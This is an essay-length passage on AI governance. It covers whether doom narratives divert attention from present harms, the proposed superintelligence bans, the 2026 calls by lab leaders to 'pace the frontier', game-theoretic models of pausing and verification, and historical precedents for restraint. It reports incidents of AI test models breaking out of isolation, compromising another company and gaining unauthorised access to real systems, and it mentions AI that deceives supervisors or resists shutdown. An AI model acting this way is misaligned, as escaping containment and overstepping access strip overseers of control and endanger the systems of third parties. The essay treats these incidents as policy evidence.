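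In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, observes that many of the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. The term usually means AI that would surpass human thinking in nearly every field. Putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate serves these people's interests, he argues, because it lets them present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, the debate overlooks people such as a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. Mitchell had made a similar charge in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), saying that the pause letter's narrative benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters.

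Asking whose interests a warning serves helps in deciding whom to trust, but it can't settle whether the danger is real. A man who sells fire extinguishers profits from talk of fires, and the building may still be burning. People in different political camps use the argument about interests. Townhall's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) uses it against a left-wing senator who wants to ban superintelligence, claiming that he has fallen for the industry's marketing. To support this, the piece wrongly describes current AI as enormous "if-then" trees. It also reports that the senator's bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, which few companies would want as advertising.

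### Testing the attention premise

The idea that stories of AI doom draw attention away from present harms was popular long before anyone measured it. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing current issues. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in an experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

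Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison.

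Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If thinking about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had read the existential headlines should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

The existential headlines mostly didn't divert attention from AI's immediate harms. As expected, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. After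 they corrected for this, the 0.12-point increase was no longer significant.

One result gives some support to the idea that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off. In the larger third study, however, the same measure was 0.11 points higher, with a p-value of 0.45. Those two figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but doesn't rule out a small one. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

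This is decent evidence against a simple version of premise 3, in which frightened readers forget about bias. Hoes described the result modestly in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

The experiments measured concern about harms, though, which is related to the diversion argument but doesn't quite test it. A person can rate biased software nine out of ten for seriousness without ever wondering who bought it. The article's reported effects also come from the existential headlines, so they are little help in judging whether glowing stories of AI's benefits distract anyone. And a respondent can give every risk a nine, whereas a council with 20 minutes left has to pick an item from the agenda.

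### Legislators, funders and the press

Like the council, many of the people whose attention matters most must divide a fixed amount of time, space or money. A parliamentary committee has a set number of hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation that gives six million of its ten million to research on extinction has four million left for everything else. A study in which people read five headlines on a laptop cannot show how years of coverage affect any of these institutions.

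O'Sullivan offers some evidence about governments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but it placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the federal government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, since absorbed into its AI Security Institute, with a mandate centred on extreme risks. These examples show where governments put their effort. Showing diversion would also require evidence that the same drafting hours and money would otherwise have gone to warehouse workers, when they might have gone to work unrelated to AI.

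Attention can also grow. If frightening headlines bring 300 people to the council's meeting and the council adds a second evening, the fraud tool may get more time than it would have in a calm year. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the general case in its title. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont addressed the question of who gains by proposing a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. By September he was proposing to ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One senator is little evidence of a general pattern, but his example shows that the same politician can take up both subjects. Nobody has yet published a study that settles the matter, which would require tracking agendas, budgets and news coverage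 over several years.

### Whether talk of doom makes people passive

Steiner's word "disempowering" makes a psychological claim, which also has only partial support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They attribute this to people's habit of avoiding thoughts of death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the story's lack of connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. That is a good reason for campaigners to change their message. But a message can fail to mobilise people without making them feel helpless, since they may already have been inactive.

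In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that three groups each present AI's path as fixed and so narrow the options that policymakers consider. People who fear extinction ask for central control by experts, while "accelerationists" want AI developed without regulation. The third group is critical scholars who concentrate on present injustice, some of whom conclude that the harms run too deep for reform to work. If Oldenburg and Papyshev are right, a person can reject visions of both doom and utopia and still be fatalistic about AI.

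Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev's own evidence is more favourable to two of these groups than that summary. They analysed one text from each. In the text on extinction, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California calls for an international effort to halt AI or regulate it strictly, and repeatedly mentions an off switch. In the other, the DAIR Institute defends a community's right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. People who thought the future was fixed would have little reason to ask for either, so a group can be pessimistic about where AI is heading and still be very confident that people could change its course.

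### When judging the technology is the choice

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bluntly state the pessimistic view. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what the finished system will pursue. In their view, a superintelligence would very probably end up with aims that have no place for people. It would be better than people at achieving its aims and would take the resources it wanted, even if the company that built it had good intentions.

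If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the diversion argument has a serious gap. Suppose the fraud tool does 2 units of harm in a careful department and 9 in a careless one. Finding out who runs it, and under what rules, could then prevent up to 7 units of harm, and arguing about whether AI is good in itself is a poor use of time. But the system they describe would do total harm in both departments, so there would be no benefit in asking who will run it. The answer to Kalluri's question about power is also strange in this case. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the institute thinks whoever controls such a system gains a short-lived advantage, after which the power belongs to the system.

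Premise 1 is still true in this case, but only barely, because the only decisions that matter are the early ones about whether to build and train the AI system. People have to judge the technology to make those decisions well, so telling them to think about choices instead of asking whether it is inherently dangerous deprives them of the information they need.

Many researchers reject the book's near-certainty, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The philosopher Huw Price answered the charge of distraction directly in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). His principle is that the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology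 that might kill everyone, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. That is 500,000 times Price's limit, and even a thousandth of that estimate would be 500 times the limit.

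An obvious objection to Price's principle is that anyone could use it to demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are very far from tiny, and that one should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. That's a fair reply, but the experts disagree widely and have no record of past extinctions to check their estimates against. The principle also only sets a bar for taking a risk seriously. A government can't use it to decide how to divide its hearings, and Price himself wants short-term and long-term risks studied together.

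### Prohibition as a decision

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

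Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. In Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In practice the statement moves the burden of proof. At present a company may build a system unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, but under the statement the company could not build it until scientists and the public were satisfied. If they were never satisfied, Russell's safety requirement would have the same effect as a ban.

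The second condition, public consent, is about who decides, not whether the technology is good or bad. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure doesn't support that claim, because people who didn't back the status quo may dislike it for other reasons or have no opinion.

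Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and formally unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the corporate penalty means forced dissolution.

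The sponsors also cited real incidents, which MeriTalk lists. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models got unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during outside evaluations, and Meta reported one of its own. None of these was a catastrophe, but they make it harder than it was in 2023 to reply that loss of control is only a story.

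Whatever its merits, the bill is a full exercise of agency, because its sponsors formed an aim that the industry had not offered as an option and tried to put it into effect. Passing it would not be enough for control, which also requires reliable enforcement. In September the Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass, and in November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI.

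The objections to the bill are more useful than the general charge of distraction because they concern what the bill would do. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), objects that it bases punishment on what systems could do rather than on harm they have done. The bill lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the bill's sponsors announced that today's models can automate research, Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw current products of the leading labs.

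Superintelligence is hard to define. An early summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which leading models arguably do already. Their later release says "exceeds" and "most domains". The listed traits also pose different kinds of danger. The ability to help someone design a biological weapon is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands, so rules about access might deal with much of that risk. A system that deceives its supervisors is dangerous even if its owner is careful. Casar combined these dangers when he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Only the rogue system supports the claim that some technology is dangerous whoever runs it, and a tighter bill might treat the two dangers separately.

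A writer in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers seriously but also asks who would gain power from the ban, which is in effect Kalluri's question. A federal department that decides which advanced systems may proceed would hold extraordinary power, and politicians could use it for their own purposes. This concern is sound. It also shows that judging a technology can belong in the same discussion as asking who gains power, since one can hardly assess a prohibition without considering both.

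### How "it depends how we use it" can divert too

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, uses the diversion argument against the bill. Sam Raus argues that talk of total shutdowns crowds out the policy conversations that matter, and that the government should police dangerous conduct instead of capability. If an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, Raus would have the government enforce existing laws. Raus gives no more evidence of crowding-out than O'Sullivan does. The proposal also works only for harms after which courts can still function.

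The phrase "if an AI system commits fraud" is odd because a court cannot fine software. It has to identify a person or a company, and Stochastic Parrots would say that the wording hides which one. The sensible remark that it all depends how we use AI can draw attention away from choices in the same way, because it directs attention to the last person who handles the system. In the invented city, the vendor's staff can say it sincerely while they train caseworkers to read scores more carefully, even though the company's bad definition of fraud stays in the model.

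The gun lobby's slogan likewise diverts attention from manufacturers' choices. This argument is even more tempting for AI, because developers make so many decisions that users never see. Steiner avoids it by naming design and development along with deployment. Shortening his message to "what matters is how we use it" omits the two stages in which the claimant, the caseworker and often the city itself had no say.

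### The version that survives

The diversion argument fails in its broad version, which says that people should stop asking whether AI is good or bad. One good set of experiments counts against its claim about attention, and no comparable evidence supports that claim, at least among the public. For some systems, whether they are good or bad may also be the most practical question to ask.

A narrower version of the argument holds up, and it relies on the second half of premise 4, about excuses. A verdict on AI as a whole doesn't make anyone responsible for a task. Whether people believe AI will save the world or end it, the head of department still sets the threshold. The people who already make the decisions lose nothing while the debate stays that general, whether or not they wanted it to. This argument doesn't require O'Sullivan's stronger suspicion that the industry arranged the debate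 for its own benefit, and it applies to optimistic talk as much as to frightening talk.

The problem, then, is stopping at a verdict on AI, as the statement "AI is a threat to humanity" does. "No company may train a system that resists being switched off, and this department will check" judges the technology more harshly, but it also names a decision and someone to make it. Likewise, a city council's resolution that AI is dangerous changes nothing for the 10,000 households unless the council acts on it, for example by refusing to buy any tool until the vendor explains how it defined fraud.

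## Whether the course of AI can still be chosen

A city council that refuses to buy a fraud-detection tool doesn't stop the vendor from selling it to another city. If the same is true of every buyer, company and government, their decisions may determine little more than who uses AI first. This worry stems from technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society must adapt to it.

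People who call AI inevitable may mean that it has only one possible path, so every society ends up with similar systems doing similar work. They may mean that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, even if its form can vary. Or they may mean only that no single actor can stop it. This last claim is the most modest, and it doesn't imply the other two. A city may be able to clear a traffic jam by charging a toll, even though no driver can clear it alone.

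The history of nuclear power suggests that a technology need not follow a single path. France and Italy both built nuclear power stations, relying on the same physics. France came to get about two thirds of its electricity from them, while Italy closed all of its stations after a referendum in 1987.

It is harder to judge whether AI will arrive whatever anyone does, because more than one person often invents the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without Bell. AI looks similar. In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them closed tomorrow, the others would probably reach the same point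 soon after. But the labs rely on many of the same investors and chip suppliers and answer to the same government, so this doesn't tell us what would happen if they all stopped.

The claim about single actors depends on incentives, especially what happens to a company or country that holds back while its rivals don't.

### How competition selects technologies

In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a mechanism for determinism. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss a view, partly because it seems to credit machines with a will of their own, which Dafoe's version does not do. In his account, groups try out different tools and ways of organising themselves, some of which bring more wealth or military power. The groups that adopt these conquer or outcompete the others, or frighten them into copying. Eventually the surviving groups look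 alike, though perhaps none of them wanted the result. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism".

Japan's history fits the theory well. In 1635 its military government, the shogunate, banned the building of large ships, and the ban lasted more than two centuries because no rival was close enough to take advantage of it. American warships arrived in July 1853, and the shogunate lifted the ban within months.

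Dafoe adds that determinism looks more plausible at larger scales. A historian who studies one shipyard for ten years sees people arguing and choosing, while one who compares empires over three centuries sees mostly what survived competition, and both can be right. Similarly, the staff of an AI lab can decide how to train their next model while the industry as a whole moves towards whatever makes money or wins wars. The same competitive pressure might lead organisations to hand more and more of their decisions to AI, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

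But what wins a competition depends on its rules, and people write many of them. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against the idea that AI's future is inevitable: new technologies develop where there is profit, and regulation changes what is profitable. This is a good reply within one country, where a legislature can bind every competitor, but it is weaker between countries because they have no common legislature. Dafoe's argument is strongest in that international case.

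### What AI companies said in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that their own race was going too fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already said so on 6 September. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*).

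Six days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was that the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would, by itself, give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The next step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.

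Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered in a post the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they released, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

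Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, summarize these statements as saying that the pace is too fast and that none of the companies can slow down alone. The leaders themselves are more guarded on the second point. They come closest to it in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is a weaker claim than that none of them can. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, reads Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back on its own when it needs to, but that this won't be enough without wider measures.

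Some companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" for so close a race, but six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. So Rosenbacke and colleagues are more accurate later in their paper, when they write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others.

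Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the same essay he says the risk of disaster depends heavily on what developers and governments choose, and rejects the idea that it is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He therefore treats the arrival of AI as inevitable, or nearly so, but thinks people can still influence how it arrives.

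Critics doubt the motives behind the plan. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that it would protect big companies from new competitors. An agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly could improve safety, but it could also raise their profits, which is why such agreements are legally suspect in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat one as a conspiracy to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei wants a waiver from Congress, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Slowing down together is difficult partly because of a law, which Congress could change.

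The US and Chinese governments were less receptive to the proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Later that month, though, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay.

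### A game between two companies

An invented game shows how two companies can both keep going even though both would rather slow down. Each chooses whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

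In a simple model, two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue development. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust can't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will pause still gains by continuing.

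If a company loses 2 for continuing while the other pauses, continuing alone brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 for pausing together. Two companies that have both paused will therefore stay paused. But if both are continuing, the penalty doesn't apply to either, and the first to pause would drop from 1 to 0. Both situations are stable, and which one the companies end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

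If A thinks B will pause with probability p, A can expect 3p from pausing. From continuing it can expect

2p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + p.

Pausing is better when 3p > 1 + p, that is, when a developer puts the probability p that its rivals will pause above one half. A belief in inevitability can therefore be self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who describes a feeling of helplessness among people who build AI and says that some of them want an outside force to stop them. If enough of them think their rivals will never pause, p stays below one half and they all continue, even under a penalty that would have kept a pause stable.

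If a law made any company that continues lose 2, whatever the other does, then continuing together would bring each company 1 − 2 = −1, while pausing alone would still bring 0. Pausing would then be better in every case, so neither company would have to guess what the other will do. Amodei favours regulating all American frontier companies for a similar reason, because regulation also covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily.

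The result depends heavily on the numbers, and companies may disagree about them. Some people in AI labs think the more careful companies should race ahead and use their lead to make the technology safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is the same as openly trying to dominate, since under both plans the good side must get there first. In the game, that belief makes pausing much harder to justify. If a company thinks that pausing while its rival continues would be a disaster worth −10 instead of 0, it would have to be about 92% sure that its rival would also pause before pausing made sense, even with the penalty of 2 for continuing alone. Each company could sincerely believe this about the other.

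Fear of the technology itself has the opposite effect. If both companies thought that racing together was worth −5 because it might end in catastrophe, each would prefer to pause if it expected the other to continue, but to continue if it expected the other to pause. The more frightened company might therefore stop while the bolder one kept racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more elaborate model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with a similar outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In that model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

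Real companies also choose more than once. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that ends if nobody else joins in. Suppose the two companies play the original game every month for a year. If both always continue, each gets 12. If one pauses in January and resumes in February because its rival hasn't followed, it gets 11. If the rival joins in February and both keep pausing for the rest of the year, it gets 33. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival will follow is above 1 in 22, or about 5%. This calculation is too favorable to pausing, since it assumes that a month's pause sets a company back only a month, when a lost lead might last for years. Irving also points out that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies are not used to doing.

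### What verification would have to supply

A penalty is useless if violations go undetected. With a penalty of 2 and a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.8, and a company that secretly continues alone still gets 3.2, more than the 3 it would get for pausing. The chance of detection has to be above one half for pausing to be the better choice. A heavier penalty could make up for weaker detection, but only if it comes soon enough, because a company that expects to become unbeatable within a year has little reason to fear a fine three years from now.

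The parties also need a rule that an inspector can check. The 1963 nuclear test treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express uses this example to question Amodei's idea of a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

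Verification of AI would therefore have to happen largely inside AI companies. This is the main purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators, and it has a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union, then enemies, agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Rules are also easier to verify if they produce simple evidence. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, apart from safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. An evaluator with access to a company's records can check when a model finished training and when staff first used it for research, which is much easier than checking whether the company is improving its models "too fast". The evaluators also have to convince the rival, which is harder if the company they inspect pays them.

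How much verification the United States and China need depends partly on how far China could get without American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have proved. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead more. These are estimates, and the Chinese government might spend more on chips and research if it saw an opening. But the estimates weaken the claim that AI will arrive on the same date whatever America does.

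### Restraint on other technologies

People have held back from some technologies they could have developed. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person. Many countries ban human cloning. In late 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, a change their children could inherit. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. One person was able to break the restraint, but no industry developed from his work.

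Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because states wanted them. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's offensive programme without waiting for the Soviet Union. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge programme. Nixon was able to stop his own country's work and help bring about a treaty that most countries seem to have kept, but he could not stop his main rival.

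Determinists can reasonably reply that these technologies offered less advantage than AI does. A country gains almost nothing by cloning people. Germ weapons act slowly, may infect the side that uses them, and add little to the power of a state that already has nuclear bombs. In the game, continuing alone was worth less than 3, so countries hardly needed the threat of a penalty to hold back. AI promises profits as well as military power, and it is already earning money.

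However, the reply doesn't explain nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty required both sides to destroy a whole class of working missiles, and they complied, destroying nearly 2,700. They could do this partly because they kept other missiles, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The treaty still shows that rivals can give up something useful if each can see that the other is doing the same. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a different problem with the comparison to nuclear weapons. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck.

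That is true of AI in general but less true of the most advanced models, which need many specialised chips. A few companies can afford them, whereas He Jiankui needed only a laboratory. Restraint in developing these models would involve fewer parties than a ban on gene editing, though each has far more to lose. It would also become less effective as cheaper methods spread, so it can delay a capability much more easily than it can prevent it permanently.

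### Choosing a direction

Even if nobody can prevent AI from arriving, people may be able to choose what kind arrives. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that inventors and investors can pursue machines that replace workers or machines that make workers more useful and give them new tasks, and that the choice depends on who has power and what is profitable. Their model for changing direction is renewable energy, where subsidies, regulation and public pressure drew money and research into solar and wind power, and costs fell steeply.

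Taxes are one way to influence the course of AI. Suppose a clerk earns 40,000 a year and employment taxes add 25%, so she costs her employer 50,000. Untaxed software that does the same job costs 45,000, so the employer buys the software. With a 10% tax on both, the clerk would cost 44,000 and the software 49,500, and she would keep her job even though the software is just as good. The tax also affects which products are worth inventing, even if lawmakers never thought of it as AI policy.

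In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticised the goal of building autonomous systems that match or beat people. They thought this goal concentrated power in a small engineering elite and was based on a mistaken view of intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when much of it comes from people working together. They wanted funders to support tools that help people cooperate, and gave Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as examples.

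Dafoe's argument is a problem for both proposals. If autonomous systems make companies richer and armies stronger, a country that invests only in cooperative tools may fall behind and end up buying autonomous ones. The direction of AI is most open to choice where the options are about equally competitive, or where a rule binds all the competitors. General-purpose models also shift much of the choice that Acemoglu and Johnson describe from the laboratory to the employer and to whoever sets the employer's taxes, because the same model can replace a clerk or help her.

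Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the time it takes to put AI to use leaves room for choice. In their framework, AI as Normal Technology, a new capability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, changed how their staff work and dealt with regulation. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans still has to decide who checks the results and who is liable for a mistake. Meanwhile, people can watch for harm and correct it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They still expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they call for institutional reform and greater resilience to harm.

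### When AI does the research

Slow adoption offers less reassurance in places that adopt AI quickly, most clearly AI companies themselves. A hospital may need years to change how its staff work, but an AI lab can start using a new model the day it finishes training. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its own successor without people, but might be able to in the near future. He called it dangerous for any company to let AI do so.

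Even sceptics of some industry claims see part of this trend. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that Google had withheld the prompt, code and logs outsiders would need to check its account. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

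If AI speeds up AI research, the time between generations of models shrinks, but legislatures still take as long to pass a law. Suppose a regulator needs nine months to study each generation. If companies release a new one every twelve months, the regulator finishes three months before the next release. If they release one every four months, two more generations appear before the regulator finishes. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about organisations could still hold for hospitals and benefits offices while people lose the chance to decide what the labs build. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that slow adoption offers no protection against an attacker, who doesn't have to reorganise a workforce before using AI to break into a network.

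The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would restore some of this delay by law. Whether they are necessary depends on how close the labs are to automating their research and how much that would speed it up, both of which remain uncertain. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take the labs' warnings seriously but do not call for an immediate slowdown. They want the government to prepare now so that it could slow the research later, and to choose measures that would do little damage if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

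### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with controlling technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of economic life that changing it is slow and expensive. One response is to prepare for a decision that may never come.

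In a hypothetical city, the benefits department could drop its fraud-detection tool in the first month by cancelling a contract, but it would have no wrongful suspensions to cite as a reason because the tool would hardly have been used. After six years, it might have thousands of complaints on file. But the tool might also be harder to drop by then, because the department might have lost the caseworkers who knew how to check claims without a score and built its budget around the savings.

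Amodei's change of mind follows the same pattern. In his September essay he says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become a "gold mine" for such research, but slowing down had become much more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and investors expect a return on them.

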